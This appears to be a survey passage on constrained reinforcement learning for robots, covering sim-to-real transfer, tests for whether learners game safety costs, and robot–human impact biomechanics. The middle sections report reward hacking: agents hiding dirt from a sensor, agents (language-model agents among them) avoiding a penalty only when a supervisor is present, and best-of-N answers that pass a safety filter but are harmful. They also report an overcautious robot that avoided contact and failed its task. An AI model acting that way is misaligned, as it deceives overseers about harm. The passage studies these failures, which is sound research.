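Most of the policies described so far ran in the simulators they trained in. Real robots have worn motors, imperfect sensors and delays, and a policy that operates right at the edge of its constraint may violate it as soon as one of these differs from the simulation.

### Small errors in what the policy observes

Liu and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic study of this problem, in 2022. They trained a simulated car, a drone and the four-legged Ant on two tasks each, Run and a version of Circle. In Run, the agent earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses them or exceeds a speed cap. They trained the policies using PPO-Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' damping terms. They then kept the policies and environments fixed and changed only the observations, shifting each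 number by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and Ant.

At each step, Liu and colleagues chose the error that would steer the policy towards the highest-cost action in one version and the highest-reward action in another. The table gives results for the highest-reward version. Its last two columns describe policies that they retrained with such errors present, and the reward lost is measured without errors.

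| Task | Cost without errors | Cost with errors | Cost with errors after retraining | Reward lost by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Run | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone Run | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant Run | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car Circle | 1.3 | 89 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone Circle | 4.6 | 20 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant Circle | 4.5 | 81 | 3.0 | 34% |

Reward-seeking errors raised the cost in every task, and in three of the six they raised it much more than cost-seeking errors did. Liu and colleagues explain this by describing the tasks as tempting problems, in which any reward above the best achievable within the cost limit requires exceeding that limit. This can account for only the four tasks in which reward rose. Reward fell in Car Circle and Drone Circle, where the robots may have lost control.

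Errors that keep reward high are also hard to notice. An operator can easily see that a robot is late, but may not learn that it has been entering forbidden areas until it hits something.

The policies' fragility more likely comes from running close to the state boundary, such as the speed cap, than from using a large cost budget, since they had almost no cost before the errors. In Car Run, the cost of 184 hardly varied between episodes, which suggests that the car violated the constraint for nearly the whole run. Its reward rose by 11%. If reward is roughly proportional to speed, the car went about a tenth faster and had about a quarter more kinetic energy. That is a real change, but much smaller than the jump in cost from 0.2 to 184 suggests.

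These are also worst cases. When Liu and colleagues instead chose errors that disturbed the policy's actions as much as possible, reward fell but cost often stayed low, perhaps because a robot that moves poorly doesn't reach the risky places. Ordinary sensor noise would probably raise cost less than the table suggests. A steady fault could come closer to the worst case. For example, a speedometer that always reads slightly low would make a policy that runs at the speed cap exceed it at every step.

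### What robust training achieves

Retraining with the errors present was effective at reducing cost. Liu and colleagues started with small errors and gradually enlarged them so that the agent would not become too cautious early on. Training with random errors was much less effective, leaving the cost under reward-seeking errors at 184 in Car Run.

The agent earned much less reward, and only half as much on Drone Circle. This is partly because it has to guard against the worst possible sensor error at every step, while real errors are seldom that bad. Liu and colleagues warn that the method could also be expensive on real robots and unstable on complex problems.

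They also derive a bound that helps to show where protection can come from. If the cost of a step is at most 1 and an error affects a single observation, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the size of the error, L is how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Because p appears in the bound, Liu and colleagues argue for keeping a safe distance from unsafe states. But with γ = 0.99 the second term in the brackets is 99 and p is at most 1, so distance barely affects the bound, while halving L halves it. The bound therefore supports responding smoothly to observations more strongly than it supports staying far from danger, although distance may matter more in practice than in this worst case.

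### When a simulator underestimates the real cost

The machine itself may also move differently from its simulated version. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, training in many simulators with different masses, frictions or motor strengths. In a CMDP, this keeps the average cost across the simulators within the limit, but the real robot's cost may be higher.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound on how much higher:

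real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average gap.

The gap is a distance between the next state a simulator predicts and the true next state. L now measures how sharply expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so even a small gap at each step can matter.

Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, both on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each policy was tested in five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

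Two simple fixes failed to prevent constraint violations after transfer. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still produced policies that broke the constraint. On the real car, As and colleagues tried lowering the training budget to 7.5 and to zero, but neither was enough. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm never found a policy that met the limit, even in simulation. A lower budget also adds the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

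Sometimes modeling a specific detail of the machine accurately matters more than training across a wide range of simulators. Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, trained a walking policy for Bolt, a light two-legged robot with no arms and points for feet. They varied the robot's mass by up to 20%, the grip of the ground and much else, but found that the simulator also had to include joint friction and motor delay. When it did not model joint friction accurately, the real robot collapsed as soon as they switched the policy on.

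### Building margin into training

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds margin where the simulators' predictions differ. At each step it runs the same action in several simulators and measures the variance v of the predicted next states. The cost becomes

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + κ v(s, a),

where κ sets the degree of pessimism. The limit stays the same, so the policy has to save budget for states in which nobody knows quite what the robot will do. For the Go1, v peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over. Using eight or more simulators kept cost within the limit on all three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number.

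The resulting policies met the constraint on both real machines and lost little reward. On the race car, they earned more reward than policies from ordinary randomization, which drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two kinds of policy performed about the same.

The size of κ largely determines both the safety margin and how much reward is lost to it. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. This is a sensible way to recover reward, but it reduces the margin. A robot tuned this way in spring might well exceed its limit by autumn, after its tyres or joints have worn.

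Limiting the cost of rare, high-cost episodes offers a different kind of margin. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, limited the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, a quantity called *conditional value at risk*. In their task, a wheeled robot crosses an arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and going closer than 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode.

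In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 98.3% of episodes with this method, compared with 76.7% for a learner that ignored cost. Avoiding collisions improved performance because a collision also prevents the robot from reaching its goal. The tail limit can't fully explain the improvement, because two other methods that also limit the worst episodes had collisions in 12% and 24% of episodes, while RCPO, which constrains average cost, had them in only 4%.

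When training the Bolt robot, Roux and colleagues treated a constraint violation as the end of the episode, so the policy lost the reward it would have earned afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, ending an episode removes about 99 units of discounted future reward, and the penalty grows with the expected future reward. This works only if future reward is positive, which their reward function ensures.

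Roux and colleagues' constraints include limits on joint torque, joint speed and the force on each foot, as well as rules for the gait. When they replaced the rule that one foot should be on the ground with a rule that allowed none or both, and retrained the policy, the robot jumped instead of walking. They did not compare Bolt's policy with one trained without constraints, so the trials don't show how much the constraints reduced speed or accuracy. The robot's top forward speed, adjusted for leg length, was similar to a person's walking speed.

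### Testing a policy before using it

Training with a safety margin doesn't establish that a particular policy is safe on a particular machine. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test called Dejavu for robots that receive a series of new policies over their working lives. The test uses only data from the policy already in use, and that policy must itself meet the limit.

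The test reweights those data to estimate what the new policy would have done. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take some action, the costs that follow that action count double, and the test multiplies these weights across steps. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost and accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests, so that the probability of ever using a policy whose cost exceeds the limit stays below a chosen level, which was 10% in the experiments.

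Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks, using a second simulator in place of the real world. In one task, the runner HalfCheetah had the same speed cap as in CRAX, 3.21 metres per second. The "real" runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger than those of the runner used in training. The limit was 5, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so the runner could exceed the cap for 5% of its discounted time.

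Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu kept to its promised failure rate. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. It trained directly in the stand-in for the real world, so transfer didn't cause these violations. CPO's updates only bound how far a new policy may exceed the limit, and it has no test to stop a policy that does. SPiDR also stayed within the limit but earned less reward than Dejavu. It also needed separate tuning for each task, and for the runner Tangri and Calliess started with a κ of 7 and ended with 0.1.

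The main drawback of Dejavu's margin is the amount of data it requires. For a noisy cost, the number of episodes needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the new policy's cost and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the data. The boundary theorem says the best permitted policy uses its whole budget, which leaves no gap, so that policy can almost never pass. The tests on the runner used about 9.6 million steps, or some 9,600 full episodes, which is manageable in a simulator but a lot for a robot.

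The guarantee also depends on the weights never exceeding a fixed cap and on the real environment not changing. In the runner task, the weights often exceeded the cap, and about 20% of their total was lost on average, which makes a new policy's cost look lower than it is. The accepted policies still did well when Tangri and Calliess evaluated them separately. If the environment changes, for example because the motors wear, the guarantee no longer covers a policy that passed earlier.

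He and colleagues check a trained policy differently. For each state on a recorded path, they assume that every input could be off by up to 0.01 and calculate bounds on the actions the network could then produce. They pick nine combinations of forward and turning speed within those bounds and simulate each for one control interval. The state counts as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine simulations. The bounds on the actions are guaranteed, but the safety test covers only the sampled actions over a single step. The method takes about 2.5 seconds per state and works only for small networks, in this case one with 26 units per hidden layer.

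### Collisions and forces on real robots

He and colleagues moved their policy from a simulated TurtleBot3 to a real Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot, and ran 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. In simulation, 99.1% of states counted as safe, compared with 99.2% in the laboratory. They conclude that the policy keeps its verified margins under real disturbances.

Collisions rose from 1.7% of simulated episodes to 8.0% of real trials (about 40 collisions), and the success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. The size of the increase in collisions is uncertain because the simulated collision rate varied a lot between training runs. The safety rate did not reflect the increase at all.

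One reason is that the safety rate is a share of *states*. If every trial lasted 100 steps and each collision involved one unsafe state, 40 collisions in 500 trials would give a safety rate of 99.92%. Even in the real trials that ended in a collision, 91% of states counted as safe. He and colleagues criticize average cost for hiding rare, serious events, but their measure has the same weakness. The check also allows for observation errors but not for motor delays, which they list among the difficulties of the real trials.

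The Jackal trials counted collisions separately from the quantity they constrained, but on the Go1, "safe" meant that joints seldom entered the outer quarter of their range. To stop the legs from hitting each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall, As and colleagues constrained joint angle, partly because the robot measures it reliably. However, legs can hit each other well inside the joint limits. SPiDR's policies completed every trial without a fall, but the policies that broke the joint constraint followed commands about as well, which suggests that the breaches seldom had serious consequences in those trials.

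The race car had a better proxy. Touching an obstacle added the car's kinetic energy at that moment to its cost, so ramming an obstacle added more than brushing against it. Each step outside the arena added 1 to the same total, whatever the car's speed. Kinetic energy is still only a proxy for damage, but a policy that meets this limit was trained with an incentive to slow down before contact.

Roux and colleagues tested the robot Bolt's balance thoroughly, pushing it more than 300 times with an instrumented stick. It also recovered after they pulled a carpet from under it. To check the limit on foot force, they estimated the average force on each foot at about 90% of the robot's weight at every speed. They take this to confirm that the limit held. But a walking robot's average upward force must be close to its weight however hard its feet land, or the robot would rise or sink. Impact damage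 depends on peak forces, which can't be determined from the average.

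## Whether learners game safety costs in controlled experiments

The Jackal's safety rate stayed at about 99% while its collisions rose, but the robot was not gaming the constraint. It gained nothing from the collisions, which kept it from reaching its goal. A good safety figure can therefore hide harm even when the learner does nothing to exploit it.

A reasonable test for gaming has three parts. The measured cost stays within its limit. A separate measure of harm, which training does not use, is at least as high as it would be without the constraint. And the learner earns more reward than it could have earned by actually reducing the harm. The separate measure is needed to tell a gamed constraint from one that works, and the gain in reward is needed because the harm may otherwise simply come from poor training. Reaching the cost limit doesn't count as gaming, because the limit permits it.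 The robot that met its limit by crossing a zone at twice the speed would count, but that example was a calculation, not an experiment.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, distinguishes between hazards that the cost omits and hazards that the cost includes but the model underestimates. Both can leave room for gaming, because a planner can satisfy its own cost condition and still do harm.

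### Hiding dirt from a sensor

Osei's cleaning gridworld comes close to a direct experiment on this question. The 5 by 5 grid starts with 20 clean cells, four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts clean-looking cells, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The bin never counts, so the highest possible reading is 24.

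Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt always reached a sensor reading of 24 and delivered nothing, while the one that cleaned it up averaged a reading of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. The sensor reading therefore gives a learner almost no incentive to clean up the dirt rather than cover it.

Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor reading, and a second on the same reading with a penalty of 2 for each piece of dirt the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. Both also received small bonuses for approaching dirt or the bin, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. These are the results of a final 40-step run of each network.

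| | Sensor reward only | Sensor reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The first robot gamed its reward, but the sensor reading alone would not have distinguished it from the second. The penalty works because hiding a piece of dirt raises the reading by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2.

Two details don't quite fit, though neither changes the main result. Osei describes the second policy as free of abandonment, but a cost of 1 with no covering means the robot ended the run still carrying a piece. Discounting may explain this. Each step of delay multiplies a penalty's weight by 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than the 1 point the robot gains by picking up the dirt. The first robot's reading is also odd, since 20 clean cells and two covered ones make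 22, not 23.

The total cost, as explained earlier, is the number of pieces that the sensor wrongly counts as cleaned. Osei therefore proves that, in every run,

proxy = true + cost,

where proxy is the rise in the sensor reading and true is the number of pieces delivered. For the second robot, this gives 3 = 2 + 1.

Since this depends on Osei having listed every way to cheat, one unlisted exploit would break it. Suppose the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor doesn't look. Each piece hidden there would raise the proxy by 1 and add nothing to the other totals, so the identity would become

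proxy = true + cost + u,

where u counts the pieces hidden in ways the cost leaves out. A cap of K on the cost would then guarantee only that true is at least proxy − K − u, and nobody would be measuring u. The penalty would also make pushing dirt behind the bin more attractive than covering it. A robot that switched from one to the other would be gaming its constraint, but Osei's gridworld has no unlisted exploit for a robot to find. The experiment also used a fixed penalty with no cost limit. It shows a learner gaming a reward and a well-informed cost stopping most of it.

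That success didn't come from the penalty alone. A robot exploring at random easily discovers covering but rarely completes a delivery, so Osei gave the second robot 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the first robot's despite the penalty. Training a robot with the demonstrations but no penalty would have helped separate the two effects. Both networks were trained on a single layout, and Osei makes no claim about others.

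### Penalties that apply only under supervision

Researchers have scored agents on measures the agents cannot see since at least *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each of its small grid environments has a visible reward and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers want. In most of the environments where the two differ, the flaw is in the reward. In Boat Race, an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and it can collect these by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. In Tomato Watering, a bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered. Both standard learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to exploit these flaws.

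Absent Supervisor is closer to a gamed safety penalty. A short path to the goal crosses a tile that incurs a penalty of 30, but only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. The hidden performance function applies the penalty whenever the agent crosses the tile. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Their measured penalty stayed low while the unmeasured violations continued, and the shorter route earned more reward, so this case meets every part of the test except that it has no cost limit. However, the designers switched the penalty off themselves, so the agents did not have to find a gap in it, and the tile does no physical harm.

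Only one of these environments, Island Navigation, has an explicit safety constraint. The agent is a robot that would break in water, and the environment gives it its distance from the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process. Neither had a way to use the constraint, so they ignored it rather than gaming it.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated these tests with language models that read the grid as text. Their prompts did not mention the penalty or the goal. Without further training, GPT-5-mini had an average visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4 in Absent Supervisor. The models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. The gap arose because the visible reward left out half of the penalties, not because the models behaved worse when unsupervised.

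Training smaller models on the visible reward produced something closer to gaming. In two of three runs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Both gaps are 15 points, as expected for any agent that crosses the tile whenever the supervisor is absent. An agent that also crossed under supervision would lose an average of 15 visible points, but the larger model was already near the maximum of about 40. It had probably learned to avoid the tile only when crossing would reduce its visible reward. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Çağatan and Zhao stopped that run before it had fully converged.

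A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents interfere with attempts to switch them off, one large model scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### What misspecified rewards show

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained learners in a video game and in more realistic simulations than grids, covering traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control. They wrote nine flawed rewards and also scored the trained policies on the true reward. In five cases the true reward fell as the learner became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some level of capability.

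The clearest example in "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" involves self-driving cars that have to merge from a ramp into a stream of human-driven cars. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average velocity. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average by keeping the more numerous highway cars moving quickly. Commute times got much worse because the people on the ramp were stuck.

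Safe reinforcement learning constrains physical quantities like average velocity, and the example shows that a learner can move such a quantity in the desired direction by absurd means. A better learner is also more likely to discover how to do this. However, Pan and colleagues rewarded the learner for maximizing velocity, and a constraint that set a minimum velocity would have given it less incentive to raise velocity.

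Later work reused these simulations mainly to define or prevent reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) confirmed that the proxies in traffic, epidemic and glucose control track the true reward under ordinary policies but stop doing so when a learner optimizes them. Keeping the learner's occupancy measure close to that of an ordinary policy prevented hacking better than keeping its individual actions close, perhaps because a few unusual actions, such as braking on the ramp, can lead to very different traffic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) developed another defence, also using the traffic and epidemic simulations. This work assumes that the flaw is in the reward.

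### Robots and simulated drivers

The recent evidence from robots and simulated vehicles is thin, and most of it also concerns rewards.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, report one of the few cases that involve a speed term. They built a traffic simulator that users can steer towards, for example, safer or slower driving. The speed term penalizes velocity, so a car can satisfy it perfectly by standing still. When one component of the system was removed, cars did this, as a separate measure of how many had stalled showed. Lu and colleagues conclude that such scores need to be read alongside checks on physical plausibility. Their system imitates recorded drivers instead of maximizing a reward under a limit, and the stalling made the simulated traffic unrealistic rather than causing injuries.

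Contact penalties can go wrong in a similar way. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a simulated robot had to press a button, and very large collision penalties led it to avoid touching anything. It had no collisions, but it failed the task with a return near zero. This is overcaution rather than gaming, since the robot gained no reward by avoiding contact.

A contact penalty can also work as intended. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a simulated hand trained without a collision penalty forced its fingertips into the piano early in training, which the simulator's soft-body physics allowed. With the penalty, it learned to use its fingertips properly sooner. Both versions eventually played equally well, so the exploit offered no lasting reward for the penalty to counteract.

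Distance is harder to judge from a robot's own data, especially when the judge is a person or a vision model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips and chose the one where a simulated claw seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Adding visual depth cues fixed the problem.

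*CriticHack* (2026) has a stronger design because it counted failures separately from the reward and included a real robot. A vision model scored how well the robot followed an instruction, such as stacking a particular object, and training on that score sometimes made the robot handle the wrong object more often. A corrected reward used a second score, taken after the simulator returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position. In the stacking task where the problem had been clear, this eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained with the corrected reward had a wrong-object failure rate about 13 percentage points lower, with an uncertainty of 10 points either way.

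The same experiments included a simpler rule, resembling an indicator cost, that set the reward to zero whenever any unnamed object moved. The rule failed on a task with drawers because robots that opened the right drawer also tended to nudge the others. The rule is a plausible stand-in for "don't disturb anything", but it counted harmless contact as failure and so removed the reward for doing the task properly.

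### A safety filter that reward can exploit

The experiment that comes closest to meeting the whole test involves text instead of robots. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a common way of using language models, in which the system generates N answers, discards those that a safety classifier rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

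Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of several hundred harmful requests. They used one classifier to filter the answers and another to judge whether the chosen answer was harmful. With one reward model, the share of chosen answers judged harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate answer (N = 1) to 13.4% with 256, even though every chosen answer satisfied the filter's constraint. The reward score also rose. The second classifier makes mistakes too, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat its judgments as the truth.

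The increase came from the ranking. At N = 256, only harmful answers remained after filtering in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but a harmful one had a higher reward score. When Wachi and colleagues changed only the reward model, harmful selections fell to 6.8%. This fits the earlier argument that optimization under a limit raises harm when harmful behaviour that the cost doesn't capture earns more reward.

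A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every answer passes the filter, a fraction ε of them are harmful, and harmful answers always have the higher reward score. The system then returns a harmful answer unless all N are safe, so

P(harmful) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.01, a single draw is harmful 1% of the time, but the best of 100 is harmful 63% of the time and the best of 500 more than 99% of the time. The filter's average accuracy is 99% in all three cases.

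Wachi and colleagues note that their theory also covers choosing among complete trajectories, provided the system generates them independently. One could therefore sample many simulated robot runs, keep those within a speed or contact limit, select the one with the highest reward and measure the force of any collisions. This would test the limit as a proxy for safety without training a new policy. It would probably understate the problem, because selecting from existing runs leaves out a learner's ability to gradually shift its behaviour towards whatever the limit misses.

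### Rare, or rarely measured

The table applies the test to the main studies. For the purposes of the table, harm includes any failure that the designers cared about.

| Study | Limit or penalty on a proxy | Separate measure of harm | Reward gained from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei, sensor reward only | None | Dirt delivered | Yes |
| Osei, with penalty | Fixed penalty | Dirt delivered | Little, from one abandoned piece |
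| Leike and colleagues, Absent Supervisor | Penalty when supervised | Penalty in all episodes | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues, merging traffic | None | Commute time | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Speed term | Share of stalled cars | No task reward |
| *Trajectory First* | Collision penalty | None | No |
| *CriticHack* | None | Wrong-object failures | Yes |
| Wachi and colleagues | Safety filter | Second classifier | Yes |

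None of these studies documents a real or simulated robot that trained under a cost limit and met it, yet did at least as much harm as before and earned more reward as a result. There is much more evidence of learners gaming rewards. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments and sorted their findings into six categories of reward hacking. Most of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected are new first-hand accounts, and their chapter on hacking covers flawed rewards and bugs in training environments. The constraints that learners break in these anecdotes are mostly ones nobody had written down.

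Learners may in fact rarely game constraints. A learner has less reason to game a cost once that cost is within the limit, and benchmark tasks are simple enough that the easiest way to reduce the cost is often the intended one. Some harm penalties work well. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty for harmful actions cut them about sixfold in a language model that carried out computer tasks, and the model took roughly as many actions as before. But its success rate was close to zero with or without the penalty, so it had little task reward to gain by cheating.

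But the lack of a separate harm measure is probably the more important reason. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), for instance, a simulated arm has to reach a goal among pillars. The pillars are not solid, so the arm can pass through them and only incur a penalty. The formula checks only the position of the arm's tip, so the forearm could sweep through a pillar without a penalty. If a learner discovered this, it could get a very low collision count while still hitting pillars.

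Benchmark scores also don't show whether a learner has exploited a gap in the cost. Tomilin and colleagues correctly write that learners can achieve higher returns within the safety budget by using more refined strategies, but exploiting a gap would also produce a higher return at an acceptable cost, and would count as progress. Even research on reward hacking tends to assume that constraints are well specified. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this assumption, although it points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward.

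The studies that did measure harm separately don't show how common gaming is either, because most of their designers planted a flaw or looked for one. Pan and colleagues' five cases out of nine come closest to a rate, but they had made the rewards wrong on purpose. Nobody has estimated the rate for physical safety costs written in good faith, and the near absence of reported cases is weak evidence of how often gaming happens.

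## What collision and pain measurements say about speed and force limits

Constrained learning experiments seldom measure harm separately from cost, but robot-safety researchers have measured it directly by driving robot arms into crash-test dummies, swinging metal edges at pigs' feet and pressing probes against volunteers until they felt pain. Their results help show whether a cap on speed or force is close to the point where contact injures someone.

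### Crash tests with robot arms

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, describe what they believe were the first robot impact tests at a standard car crash-test centre. A 14-kilogram arm designed to work beside people struck the head, neck and chest of a Hybrid III, the usual dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Every injury measure fell in the lowest quarter of the band that Europe's car-safety programme colours green. The arm then hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and in the head at up to 1.5, without injury. These results are reassuring about this arm, but tests on one volunteer are weak evidence about people in general.

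The best-known measure in these tests is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). It is the largest value, over all short intervals, of the head's average acceleration raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the interval's length. Acceleration has to be in units of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. Two early robotics papers mistakenly used metres per second squared, which inflates the HIC by a factor of about 300.

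Simulations by Haddadin and colleagues suggested that the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) stops rising once a robot is heavy enough. To check this, they drove three industrial arms, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, into a simplified dummy head. The HIC rose steeply with speed but levelled off as the robots got heavier, as predicted. Even the heaviest robot, at its top speed of 3.7 metres per second, scored 246, which corresponds to about a 3.6% chance of a serious head injury. Once a robot is much heavier than the head, extra mass hardly changes the HIC, so they compare being hit by a very heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed.

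These results depend on the head being free to move, on blunt contact and on the HIC, which is poorly suited to robots. The HIC is used in car crash tests, which usually start at about 10 metres per second, and it mainly separates life-threatening injuries from lesser ones. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) note that no service robot of the time exceeded the HIC's critical thresholds, so it gave little insight into minor injuries. In the industrial robot tests, the HIC was low even when contact forces reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. Haddadin and colleagues therefore used the force at which each bone breaks instead.

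### A spring between two masses

A simple model connects speed to force. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the give in the skin and bone. Let m_R be the robot's *reflected mass*, which is how heavy the robot is in effect at the point and in the direction of contact. Let m_H be the effective mass of the body part. The two combine into a reduced mass

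μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R).

If the robot arrives at relative speed v, the energy that goes into compressing the spring is μv²/2. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). At the moment of greatest compression the two are equal:

μv²/2 = F²/(2k), so F = v√(μk).

If the body part can withstand a force of F_max, the highest allowable speed is

v_max = F_max/√(μk).

When m_R is large, μ nearly equals m_H, which explains why the effect of robot mass levels off. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a reflected mass of about 17 kilograms already produces 90% of the largest possible force on a free head. This implies a head mass of roughly 4 kilograms.

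If the head is against a wall and cannot recoil, m_H is effectively infinite and μ equals m_R, so force keeps rising with the robot's mass.

Haddadin and colleagues give a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre and a breaking force of 660 newtons for the upper jaw. Their figures for the forehead imply about 1,000,000 newtons per metre and roughly 4,000 newtons. With these values and a 4-kilogram head, the model predicts a fracture above the following speeds, in metres per second.

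| Robot and its reflected mass | Jaw, head free | Forehead, head free | Jaw, head clamped | Forehead, head clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight arm, 4 kg | 1.48 | 2.83 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Small industrial arm, 12 kg | 1.20 | 2.31 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Medium industrial arm, 67 kg | 1.07 | 2.06 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Large industrial arm, 1,870 kg | 1.04 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

No single speed cap suits all of these cases. When the lightweight arm hits a free head, the limit for the forehead is almost twice that for the jaw. When the jaw is clamped, the limit for the lightweight arm is about 20 times that for the largest robot. A cap of 1 metre per second would prevent every predicted fracture when the head is free, but would still permit fractures in five of the six clamped-head cases with industrial arms.

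The formula agrees well with the more detailed simulations that Haddadin and colleagues ran for clamped heads. At 2 metres per second, it gives jaw forces of 1.3, 2.2 and 5.2 kilonewtons for the three lighter robots, and the simulations gave 1.2, 2.2 and 5.1. For the largest robot it gives 27 kilonewtons, compared with 23.6 in the simulation, where the robot braked as hard as it could. Because the table ignores braking, it overstates the danger of heavy robots at very low speeds.

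The model probably overestimates the risk to bones as well. It predicts a broken forehead at an impact energy of about 10 joules, but in drop tests with cadaver heads, fractures were unusual below 50 joules, though in other tests they occurred at 37. Haddadin and colleagues attribute the difference to their stiffness values, which ignore how slowly force builds up at the start of an impact, and estimate that their limits are conservative by about a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise the speeds in the table, but the large differences between them would remain.

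Haddadin and colleagues used these results to criticise the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The standard allowed people and robots to work together if the robot's tool moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, or if the robot's power stayed within 80 watts or its force within 150 newtons. They found that these limits had no biomechanical basis and restricted robots far more than blunt impacts required. They acknowledged that the speed limit was also meant to give people time to get out of the way.

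Their criticism that a cap of 0.25 metres per second is much too strict is convincing for a light arm and a free head. But the same cap can be too loose for larger robots. For the medium robot and a clamped jaw, the model predicts a fracture at almost exactly that speed. For the largest robot, the predicted force before braking is five times the breaking force, and braking would probably not reduce it to a safe level.

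### Slow contact that breaks bones

Speed is even less useful when an arm is nearly straight. In that position, called a *singularity*, the joints can turn quickly while the hand barely moves, and a modest torque at the joints produces a very large force at the hand. If someone's head is between the hand and a wall, the arm can crush it slowly. The HIC would stay low because the head hardly accelerates, and a speed cap wouldn't prevent the injury.

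Haddadin and colleagues calculated how close to full extension the lightweight arm would have to be to break a clamped jaw. Without collision detection, the arm could break the jaw when it was still more than 27 centimetres short of full extension. When the robot stopped as soon as it sensed an outside torque of 10% of its maximum, that distance shrank to about 2 centimetres. In a fuller simulation with a more sensitive detector, the force never became high enough to break the jaw.

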